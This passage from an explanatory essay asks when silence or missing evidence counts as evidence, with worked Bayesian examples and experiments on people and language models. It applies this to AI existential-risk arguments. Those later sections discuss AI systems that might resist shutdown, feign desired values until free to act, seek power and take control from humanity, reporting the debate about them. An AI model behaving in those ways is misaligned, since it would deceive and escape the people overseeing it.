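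Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people attend to such opportunities. Zhao reanalysed five experiments in which adults and children learned invented languages. Learners were more reluctant to use a familiar word in a construction they had never heard it in if they had heard it in another construction with the same meaning. The difference was 0.85 points on a five-point scale. This fits Brooks's view that a silence is stronger evidence when something else takes the place of the missing thing. The experiments did not vary the number of settings while holding the number of occasions fixed, so they don't show whether learners follow that part of the mathematics.

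### What the silent person wants others to believe

The sources discussed so far had no stake in the matter, but people who do have one often stay silent because they want neither to admit something nor to lie about it. If someone accuses a man of having an affair and he says nothing, most people conclude that he is having one. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) describes this reasoning with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by rules for how each affects the probabilities of the others.

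Their network covers whether the source is in a position to know the truth, what they want the audience to believe and how strongly, and how much pressure they face to be accurate. A source who knows the truth and is happy for others to know it will tell it. A source who finds the truth unwelcome will lie if there is little pressure to be accurate, and say nothing if there is a lot. A source with no strong preference says what they believe. A source who knows nothing stays silent, unless they have a strong preference and face little pressure to be accurate. Then they make the claim that suits them.

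Suppose a finance minister wants the public to believe that a tax reform worked, but she will not lie. There is an 80 per cent chance that she has read the official assessment. A journalist asks her whether the reform worked, and she ignores the question. If it worked, she would be silent only if she had not read the assessment, a 20 per cent chance. If it failed, she would be silent whether or not she had read it. Her silence is therefore five times as likely if the reform failed as if it worked, so from even odds we should now be 83 per cent confident that it failed. If there were only a 20 per cent chance that she had read the assessment, her silence would be 1.25 times as likely, and we should be 56 per cent confident. If the journalist instead asked an opponent who wanted the reform to have failed, silence would suggest that it had worked.

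Young and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They gave 325 British participants eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. The question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reform had improved the nation's wealth, where the government would want the answer to be yes, or whether it had worsened the nation's debt, where the government would want the answer to be no. Participants then rated how confident someone who heard about the exchange should be that the reform had succeeded.

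Another 49 people estimated the inputs. For example, their average estimate of the chance that the politician had the relevant knowledge was 72 per cent for the finance minister and 45 per cent for the junior politician. With these estimates, the network predicted the average rating for each of the eight dialogues, and its predictions accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between those ratings. Participants took silence as a sign of the answer the politician would not want to give, and did so more strongly when the politician was better informed or was speaking in parliament. The fit is impressive, although we can't tell from eight averages how closely any individual followed the network.

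The other study, which they ran first, matched the predictions less closely. In its scenarios, a man called Keith said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had committed an offence at work. The scenarios varied whether Keith was Carl's friend or enemy, whether he worked with Carl every day or rarely saw him, and whether he was asked at an official enquiry or a company party. A programming error excluded some participants at random, leaving 185 people and 939 ratings. When Keith was a friend, the ratings followed the predicted pattern. When he was an enemy, his silence made Carl seem less guilty than a friend's silence did, as predicted. But an enemy's silence was also predicted to carry more weight when Keith knew Carl's work well and when he was asked at the enquiry, and it carried less in both cases.

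Young and colleagues suggest that participants expected Keith to fear how his other colleagues would react if he got Carl into trouble. This remains a guess, because Young's team could not find a version of the network that included such loyalty and reproduced the results. But fear of a reaction is a reason for silence that has nothing to do with lying, and an AI researcher who worries about offending an employer would have the same reason.

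A reason of this kind weakens the evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that the finance minister's party has told her not to discuss the reform. She would be silent 60 per cent of the time if the reform worked and always if it failed, so the ratio drops from 5 to 1.7. If ten ministers ignore the question and the same order may cover them all, their silences may share a cause, and the ratio for all ten together cannot exceed 2.

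### Do people check the conditions?

Psychologists have tested whether people distinguish good arguments based on missing evidence from bad ones. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that the textbook examples are weak because of their content, and that other arguments of the same form are reasonable. Participants in their experiment found an argument more convincing when it relied on 50 tests that had found nothing than on just one.

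Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, apply this to the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The argument is weak because we doubt that any test could detect ghosts and because ghosts seemed improbable to begin with. They also explain that finding something is often better evidence than finding nothing, because many tests miss real effects more often than they report imaginary ones. In the drug trial with 80 per cent power, a positive result would make us 94 per cent confident that there was an effect, while a negative result would make us 83 per cent confident that there was none.

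In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005), Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir asked 73 people at Cardiff University to rate arguments on topics such as privatising public transport from 0 to 10. Arguments for a positive claim scored 4.53 on average, and arguments for the matching negative claim scored 4.27. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television interview, averaged 3.21. The difference between reliable and unreliable sources was therefore about nine times the difference between positive and negative claims.

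Another experiment, with 72 students, varied how complete the source was likely to be. A railway timetable should list every stop, but a newspaper archive will not mention every secret treaty. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic. If everybody has replied, the fact that Smith hasn't said he is *not* coming is strong evidence that he will come, but it is no evidence if nobody has replied yet. The students' ratings depended on both the source and which statement was missing from it. They gave 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue did not say it was absent, but 4.0 to the argument that it was absent because the catalogue did not say it was there.

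Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested the knowledge and expected-mention conditions more directly in *Damned by Faint Praise*. They showed 95 students an application from a schoolboy, James, to study mathematics at university. Some then read a reference from his mathematics teacher, which said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. Their ratings of James fell, even though the letter contained nothing bad about him. When the same words came from a tutor who met James once a term, the ratings did not reliably change, because the tutor could hardly have known how good he was at mathematics. When the teacher had first praised James's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings.

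The students who read only the faint praise also estimated how likely the referee was to leave out James's mathematical ability if he was good at mathematics, and if he was not. Of the 62 who answered, 58 thought the omission more likely if he was bad at it. None of the other four lowered their rating, as the theory predicts, but four people are too few to show much. If half of all readers lowered their ratings whatever they believed, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four did. The correlation between the students' ratings and those that Harris and colleagues calculated from the students' estimates was 0.43, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. The figure for the politicians was 98 per cent, but it was calculated from averages, in which differences between individuals cancel out.

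In all these experiments, the missing statement was pointed out or very easy to notice. People do worse when they have to think of it for themselves. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them mainly the numbers that agreed with their guess. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

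In one round, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers were both below 100, so they would average 70, and the best estimate was 110. Anyone who ignored them would answer 130. The 74 participants in this condition answered 119 on average. A control group of 38, who saw a 70 on the screen in place of each hidden number, answered 110 on average. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help, but a simple reminder to think about the unseen numbers reduced the error by about half. Enke concludes that many people did not think of the missing numbers at all.

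People can also give too little weight to a motive for silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied a game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

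### Do language models check the conditions?

Language models often make the opposite mistake, treating something as absent because an incomplete source doesn't list it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,500 pairs of invented examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and listed facts, and differed only in how much the source covered. For instance, a model might be asked whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and be given a list in which no title did. If the list was the official index of the whole conference, the right answer was no. If it was the top 20 search results, or a complete index of only the main track, the right answer was that the list wasn't enough to tell.

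The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B, all fairly small, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. Without special instructions, they wrongly answered no in 37, 41 and 76 per cent of the cases where the source did not settle the question. They did worst when they had to infer from the type of source, without an explicit statement, whether it was complete. In these cases, under the four main sets of instructions, they judged 82 to 100 per cent of the complete sources correctly but only 0 to 28 per cent of the partial ones.

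Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced incorrect "no" answers to 28, 12 and 25 per cent. Other instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. When Qwen had to check its own answer, its incorrect "no" answers fell to 9 per cent, but it failed to answer "no" in 42 per cent of the cases where "no" was correct. Min and colleagues also had the models write down what the question asked about and what the source covered before answering. When the final answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the source's coverage, which accounted for 45 to 72 per cent of errors, depending on the model.

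They found similar problems in 1,599 examples built from real conference proceedings and drug labels. When the source was an incomplete list of conference papers and the models had no special instructions, in 74 per cent of cases Qwen correctly said that it could not tell, compared with 20 per cent for Claude Haiku and less than 1 per cent for Gemma. Anyone who asks one of these models whether a claim has ever been published should therefore find out what it searched before accepting a no.

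## When what is missing is a counterargument

Suppose a complete search finds no rebuttal of some argument, meaning no public, reasoned statement of what is wrong with it. The argument may still have a flaw, because someone has to find the flaw, and even people who know the argument well can miss it. A chronicle that doesn't mention a fire is different, because a chronicler who lived nearby would have learned of the fire without trying.

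Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, provide a good example. They rated 951 critiques of arguments about philosophy, politics, AI safety and other subjects. One of the arguments goes from apparently factual premises to a moral conclusion, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
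2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The flaw is in line 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That is a moral claim, although it doesn't look like one. A more obvious critique is that line 1 already contains an "ought", but this fails because line 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could be wrong. Three human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 for how successfully it attacked its target. They gave the critique of line 1 scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, and all gave the critique of line 2 a score of 1. The language model Claude Opus 4 gave the critique of line 1 a score of 0.9.

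For arguments, the knowledge condition has two parts, because the silent person must have studied the argument and been able to see what is wrong with it. In McGrew's calculation, the probability that an author noticed the event becomes the product of two probabilities. If a researcher has a 50 per cent chance of having studied an argument, and someone who studies it has a 20 per cent chance of seeing a flaw if there is one, the researcher has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing a real flaw. Suppose the researcher would certainly publish any flaw they noticed, and the argument is initially 50 per cent likely to have no flaw. The researcher's silence then raises that probability to only 53 per cent.

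A reader's chance of seeing a flaw in an argument depends on skill. Here is a false proof that 1 = 0. Let a and b both equal 1. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², which factors as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Dividing both sides by a − b gives a + b = b, so a = 0. But a is 1, so 1 = 0. The mistake is dividing by a − b, which is zero. Someone who has never learned that division by zero is not allowed could check every line and find nothing wrong.

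Sometimes even experts can't agree on what is wrong with an argument. A man with a full head of hair isn't bald, and removing one hair never makes anyone bald, so we can remove his hairs one at a time and conclude that nobody is bald. Philosophers have studied this argument for more than two thousand years and still disagree about which step is wrong, though everyone knows the conclusion is false. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl uses such cases to argue that people can know an argument is misleading without being able to say where it goes wrong. Fantl thinks that failing to find a flaw gives the least support to an argument when the failure would be unsurprising even if the argument were misleading. In that case, the likelihood ratio of the silence is close to 1.

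### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists face a similar kind of silence. String theory is a proposed theory of gravity and all the other forces, and nobody can test its distinctive predictions because the experiments would need far too much energy. Many physicists trust it anyway, partly because nobody has found another theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, examine whether this is a good reason. The argument goes like this:

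1. Theory H meets several demanding requirements.
2. Despite a lot of effort, scientists have not found another theory that meets them.
3. So there is one good reason to believe H.

String theory makes no predictions about what physicists will manage to invent, so it isn't obvious why line 2 is evidence for H. Dawid and colleagues connect the two through the number of alternatives that exist, including those nobody has thought of. If there are few, scientists are more likely to have found none. H is also more likely to be right if there are few, because scientists have no reliable way of picking the right theory from many that fit the data. So the failed search is evidence that there are few alternatives, which in turn is evidence for H.

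"The No Alternatives Argument" (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2015) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search for alternatives to a hypothesis H must raise the probability that H agrees with all observations, past and future. This holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

One of their examples is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that nothing else could account for the data. They were confident that experiments would confirm the mechanism, though not any particular version of it. Experimenters found a Higgs particle in 2012.

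### When nobody has a good argument for a claim

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, use the same structure to show that the lack of a good argument for a claim can count against the claim. One of their examples is someone who leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous. Let H be the claim that it is dangerous. Let F be the fact that this person has not found a good argument for H, and let Yᵢ mean that exactly i good arguments for H exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. There are four conditions:

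1. The person is unsure how many good arguments exist: P(Yᵢ) < 1 for every i.
2. H is more probable if more good arguments exist: hᵢ = P(H | Yᵢ) rises with i.
3. A person is less likely to have found none if more exist: fᵢ = P(F | Yᵢ) falls as i rises.
4. For someone who already knows how many exist, failing to find one is no further evidence about H: P(H | Yᵢ, F) = P(H | Yᵢ).

The second and third conditions allow some numbers to make no difference. But there must be at least two numbers, i and a larger number j, that are both possible and for which hᵢ is less than hⱼ and fᵢ is greater than fⱼ. Then P(H | F) < P(H), so the failure to find an argument lowers the probability of the claim. (Eva and Hartmann's preprint has i larger than j, but this must be a slip because it contradicts their own conditions.)

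Suppose there are either three good arguments that the fan is dangerous or none, and the two cases are equally likely. The probability of danger is 70 per cent if there are three and 10 per cent if there are none, so before any search it is 40 per cent. Someone who spends an evening looking has a 20 per cent chance of missing all three arguments if they exist, and will find nothing if there are none.

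In 500 of 1,000 such cases, no arguments exist, so the search always fails, and the fan is dangerous in 50 of them. In the other 500, the search misses all three arguments 100 times, and the fan is dangerous in 70 of those 100 cases. The search therefore fails in 600 cases, and the fan is dangerous in 120 of them, so a failed search lowers the probability of danger from 40 per cent to 20 per cent.

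With two possible numbers, i and j, the change is

P(H | F) − P(H) = P(Yᵢ) × P(Yⱼ) × (hᵢ − hⱼ) × (fᵢ − fⱼ) / P(F)

For the fan this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.6) × 0.8 / 0.6, or −0.2. The inference fails if any factor in the numerator is zero, because the whole change is then zero. One of the first two factors is zero if we already know how many arguments exist, hᵢ − hⱼ is zero if the number has no bearing on the claim, and fᵢ − fⱼ is zero if the search had no chance of finding anything. When there are more than two possible numbers, the proof adds up a similar term for every pair.

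### Missing rebuttals

Now suppose H is the conclusion of an argument, and we count rebuttals of that argument instead. A rebuttal exists if somebody could correctly make it, even if nobody has. More rebuttals make H less probable, so hᵢ falls as i rises, as it does when we count rival theories. Failing to find a rebuttal therefore raises the probability of H.

Suppose an argument is equally likely to have no rebuttals or two. Its conclusion is 80 per cent likely to be true if it has none and 30 per cent likely if it has two, so before anyone looks for rebuttals, the conclusion is 55 per cent likely to be true. The table shows how that probability changes when nobody finds a rebuttal.

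| Chance that the search would have found a rebuttal if any exist | Probability that the conclusion is true, given that nobody found one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 55.1% |
| 0% | 55% |

The support shrinks to nothing as the search gets worse. This matters for any argument that is famous but that few people have examined. Suppose a thousand researchers have heard of an argument, ten have studied it, and each of the ten had a 5 per cent chance of finding a rebuttal if one existed. If they worked independently, there was a 40 per cent chance that at least one would have found it, and their failure raises the probability of the conclusion to 61 per cent. The 990 who have only heard of the argument add nothing. If the ten had the same training, and it left them all with the same blind spot, their failure may be no stronger evidence than one researcher's,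 which would raise the probability only to 56 per cent.

Dellsén similarly argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that the significance of missing rival theories depends on social and historical factors, such as how scientific communities are organised. Dardashti and Hartmann add in *Assessing Scientific Theories* that the lack of alternatives is informative only if scientists have tried to explore the possibilities. They point out that physicists don't usually set out to produce rival theories, and may have to start doing so if they want to use this argument. Likewise, the lack of a rebuttal is much better evidence for an argument if the field has paid people to attack it than if everyone was busy with something else.

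The fact that nobody has rebutted an argument is evidence for it only if we are also unsure whether a rebuttal exists. Everyone is already certain that the argument about baldness has a flaw, so another century without an agreed rebuttal would not make it any more likely that nobody is bald. Likewise, if a computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof, we already know there is nothing to rebut, so it makes no difference that nobody has done so.

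The number of rebuttals must also be evidence about whether the conclusion is true. A student's proof of Pythagoras's theorem may have a dozen flaws, but the theorem is no less certain, because there are plenty of good proofs. The lack of a rebuttal matters most when the argument is the main reason to believe its conclusion.

This connection is looser for rebuttals than for rival theories. If five incompatible theories fit the data equally well, at most one can be right, so on average each has at most a 20 per cent chance. No such rule links the number of rebuttals to the truth of a conclusion, since one decisive rebuttal defeats an argument and a second adds little. It is therefore usually simpler to ask whether any good rebuttal exists than to estimate how many there are. The proof allows this because it requires only two possibilities that differ.

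People may also disagree about whether anyone has found a rebuttal. Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, and their raters often agreed closely. But one critique in their collection concerns approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. An advocate had written that voters could express their honest preferences without thinking strategically. According to the critique, someone who likes A and B almost equally, and hates C, should vote only for A if C has no chance and B might beat A. Four raters scored the critique's strength between 0.55 and 0.94, although their overall ratings were within 0.08 of each other. Anyone who says that nobody has rebutted an argument is making a judgement like this about every attempt so far.

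### Hard problems and weak support

Scientists may have failed to find an alternative only because the problem is too hard for them. Dawid and colleagues include the problem's difficulty in their model as a separate variable. They show that a failed search can support the hypothesis that the problem is hard more than it supports the theory.

The same can happen with rebuttals. In the example above, suppose any rebuttals are equally likely to be easy to find (a 90 per cent chance of success) or hard to find (a 10 per cent chance). If nobody finds one, the probability that the conclusion is true rises from 55 to 63 per cent. But the probability that rebuttals would be hard to find rises by more, from 50 to 63 per cent.

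The proof therefore shows that there is some support, but not how much. Menon (2018) objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that this support may be negligible, and also denies that Eva and Hartmann's version is analogous to the original. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the starting probabilities needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field.

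This reply depends on the field having been successful. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) accepts that nobody can show the no-alternatives argument to be significant by itself. The argument becomes stronger if earlier theories with no known alternatives went on to make correct predictions, as the Higgs mechanism did. Dawid and colleagues concede that philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests, so nobody can measure how much the lack of alternatives supports them.

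To judge an unrebutted argument this way, we would need to know how often the conclusions of similar arguments turned out to be true after ten or twenty years without a rebuttal. AI risk arguments have no such record, because their main prediction is a catastrophe that has not happened.

### When both sides lack arguments

Eva and Hartmann consider the objection that if a lack of good arguments for God's existence counts against it, then a lack of good arguments against God's existence should count in its favour. Where both are missing, each side can cite the other's lack of arguments, and the method seems useless.

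They agree that this is a serious restriction, because someone who considers only one of the two silences is usually ignoring relevant evidence. But they think there are exceptions, in which a person has views about possible arguments for a claim but none about possible arguments against it. (Their sentence about which side may then use the silence reverses the two sides.) The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought claims about existence were like this. Nobody has a separate proof that there are no green goblins. We disbelieve in them because there is no good reason to believe in them, so there is no second silence to consider.

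This reasoning is convincing for goblins but much less so for most claims that people argue about. A manufacturer could test a fan overnight and publish the results, which would be a good argument that it is safe. Someone could likewise argue that a particular way of building AI prevents a catastrophe. In such cases, a lack of arguments on either side counts as evidence.

However, the two silences cancel out exactly only if both searches were equally likely to succeed and their results would have mattered equally. In the fan example, the failed search multiplied the odds against danger by about 2.7. Suppose the same person also looks for good arguments that the fan is safe, and finds none. If this silence is independent of the first and equally strong, the probability of danger rises from 20 per cent back to 40. If the person barely looked, so that the second silence multiplies the odds of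 danger by only 1.1, the probability rises to just 22 per cent.

Both sides can also appeal to the same silence. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, considers what laypeople should do about objections to established science that they can't assess, such as a video that disputes climate research. Levy thinks they can often reason that if the objection were any good, experts would have dealt with it by now. They need good grounds to believe three things:

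1. Experts would have addressed the objection if it was worth addressing.
2. Experts would have changed their minds if it was good enough.
3. The layperson would have heard about the change.

The last of these fails for obscure subjects. If volcanologists revised the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, most people would never find out.

An AI risk argument is an objection to the view that AI development is safe. Under Levy's rule, AI researchers' silence would count against the argument, but under the reasoning about missing rebuttals, it counts in the argument's favour. Both inferences depend on researchers having studied the argument. They reach opposite conclusions because Levy expects experts to ignore a bad argument, as Karnofsky first guessed they were doing, while the other inference relies on someone publishing what is wrong with it.

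Levy's second condition offers a way to distinguish researchers who cannot answer a strong argument from those who think it too weak to deserve a reply. Studying the argument should make only the first group more worried, so it is useful to know whether researchers' opinions changed after they studied it, even if they published nothing. Levy admits that someone who misuses the rule to dismiss good objections to bad science may feel just as justified as someone who uses it correctly.

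### Unrefuted and true

Even with a perfect search, the conclusion in the table is only 80 per cent probable. An argument's conclusion can be false even if nobody has rebutted it. The simplest reason is that nobody can yet test one of its premises.

In 1900, for example, someone could have argued that the far side of the Moon has as many dark plains as the near side, because the same processes shaped both. Nobody could have shown this to be false, since nobody had seen the far side. A Soviet probe photographed it in 1959, and it has hardly any dark plains. Until then, the argument would have gone unrefuted whether or not its conclusion was true, so the lack of a refutation was no evidence either way. A critic could still have replied that nobody knew whether the same processes had shaped both sides equally. That would have been a fair reason not to rely on the argument, but not proof that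 its conclusion was false.

An argument with many uncertain premises can also be hard to refute. Suppose it has five independent premises, each 80 per cent likely to be true. A critic who calls any one of them false will probably be wrong. But the chance that all five are true is only 33 per cent, so the argument is much weaker than the failed criticisms suggest.

Dardashti and Hartmann distinguish confirming a theory, which means raising its probability, from accepting it. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1 to 5 per cent confirms it, but nobody should accept a theory that is only 5 per cent likely. Debaters often miss this distinction when an opponent has no answer. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, cites the fallacy of "absolutizing the failure of defense", which means treating a conclusion that stands only for the time being as if it were deductively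 proven.

Researchers can already test some premises of most AI risk arguments, for example by checking whether today's AI systems deceive their users or resist being shut down. But they can't yet experiment on a system capable of taking control from humanity, so a false premise about how such a system would behave could survive for years, even if many people looked for the mistake.

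## Whether AI risk arguments are unanswered, and whether researchers know them

People draw three different conclusions from the supposed silence of experts about AI risk arguments:

- No expert has refuted the arguments, so they are sound.
- Experts do not raise the alarm, so there is no danger.
- Experts ignore the arguments, so they must have private reasons for rejecting them.

Each conclusion needs different evidence. To conclude that the arguments are sound, we need to know that capable people studied them, would probably have found any flaw, and would have published it. To conclude that there is no danger, we need to know that experts would recognise a danger and warn the public. To conclude that researchers have private reasons for rejecting the arguments, we need to know that they have heard the arguments and have no other cause for ignoring them, such as being busy.

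The conclusions also conflict, because the arguments are not sound if researchers have good private reasons for rejecting them. But all three depend on the claim that experts are silent, which is the easiest part to check.

### Have experts raised the alarm?

AI researchers have spoken publicly about the risk of extinction. In 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it, as Klainerman (2026) recalls in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at those two companies, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within a few years. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts. In *Top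 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These warnings don't prove that the danger is real, but they show that researchers have not been generally silent, so we can't infer from silence that we are safe. The claim that most experts are calm also looks doubtful. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

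### Have critics answered the arguments?

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the fullest early statement of the AI risk arguments. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained in an interview that the book had met with few "detailed, good faith critiques" (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He named as exceptions the economist Robin Hanson, the essayist Brian Tomasik, and Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers. Many other critics asked why a superintelligent machine would do something as stupid as turning the world into paperclips. Bostrom had already answered this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be very intelligent and have almost any goal.

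Garfinkel thought readers who noticed a gap in the arguments often assumed someone more expert had already filled it, perhaps in a private document. They also assumed that because the arguments were widely accepted, other people had checked them. If so, readers stayed silent before 2020 for the same reasons, and their silence was weak evidence that the arguments were sound.

Critics also need a written argument to reply to. Garfinkel could not find any piece of writing longer than about a page that used human evolution to argue for a sudden jump in AI abilities, although people often made this argument in conversation.

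Grace's outline of the basic case has three parts. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will probably end up controlling the future. Since Garfinkel's complaint, critics have published replies to all three parts:

- Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether AI systems will pursue goals single-mindedly and whether those goals will be bad.
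- The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the standard case uses "intelligence" in two different senses.
- *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* replies to a 2023 podcast in which Yudkowsky said that AI was almost certain to end humanity.
- Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out and assess three objections from the media: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human weakness, and that people will have chances to intervene.
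- Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, especially its comparison of AI training to evolution and its claim that engineers will get only one try.
- Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from "power is useful" to "AI systems would disempower humanity".
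- Klainerman, a mathematician, disputes the prediction that AI will improve itself at an ever faster rate.

The replies about goals rely partly on how AI systems learn. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, so an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might create a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look human, yet systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Someone drawing a face from memory might, just as someone writing down human values might forget boredom. Grace accepts that this reply fails if an AI only pretends to have the values we want until it is free to act on its own.

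Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, and that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so its results should be easier to predict. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison, although it doesn't show that training is predictable enough.

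They also complain that the theory is unfalsifiable. But they argue that millions of ordinary conversations with AI systems count against it, which they could not do if no observation were relevant. Even if a claim can't be tested, that is only a reason not to rely on it, and the claim may still be true. Before a spacecraft photographed the far side of the Moon in 1959, for example, nobody could check claims about what it looked like, but that didn't make them false.

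Thorstad's reply concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would find the same things useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Thorstad separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

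The AI risk argument depends on the last claim, but its defenders often argue only for the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence than the bank example. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, point out that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly answer is little evidence of what a system would do.

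Most of these critics say the arguments lack support, not that the conclusion is false. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says this explicitly about Thorstad's earlier work and a similar paper by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Garfinkel compares his own objections to finding a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to repair the proof, but until someone does, nobody should treat the theorem as proved.

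Refuting one step may also leave the conclusion standing because it can be reached another way. Klainerman compares self-improving AI to chemists' attempts to create life. Chemists can make many of the parts of a cell, but they can't get the parts to sustain one another. Similarly, AI systems can already improve some of their own parts under human direction, but Klainerman sees no sign of a process that would keep going by itself. Even if he is right, Grace's outline doesn't depend on such a process, because AI systems could also gain control gradually by acquiring more power and resources than people have. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who think critics often mistake a set of separate routes to catastrophe for a single story.

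Some popular objections don't rebut AI risk arguments. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which could be true even if every one of those arguments were sound. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that it is true. For example, they think ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI funding from 2022 better than talk of extinction does. The objection that people will have chances to intervene does contradict a premise of the case for AI risk, so it is a rebuttal if someone can support it.

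People have therefore answered AI risk arguments, but a narrower silence remains. Swoboda and colleagues still found hardly any systematic academic rebuttals in 2025, and most of the critics listed above are philosophers, forecasters or company founders, plus one mathematician, rather than academic machine learning researchers. No one has produced a refutation that both sides accept.

### Do machine learning researchers know the arguments?

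Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts about this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Most invitees had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. About 66 per cent of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, 9 per cent were AI safety researchers and 8 per cent did something else.

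Participants rated how well they knew terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". For each term, the table gives the percentage who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

| Term | Academics | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 30 | 33 |
| Scalable oversight | 63 | 58 |
| Instrumental convergence | 70 | 63 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80 | 77 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 2 |
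| Empirical risk minimisation | 26 | 43 |
| Markov random fields | 44 | 41 |

The first four are AI safety terms, and the other three come from ordinary machine learning. Scalable oversight means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to build AI around what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

The survey's abstract is wrong to say that only 21 per cent of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. According to the results, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. So at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and more had if any of the 63 per cent knew the name.

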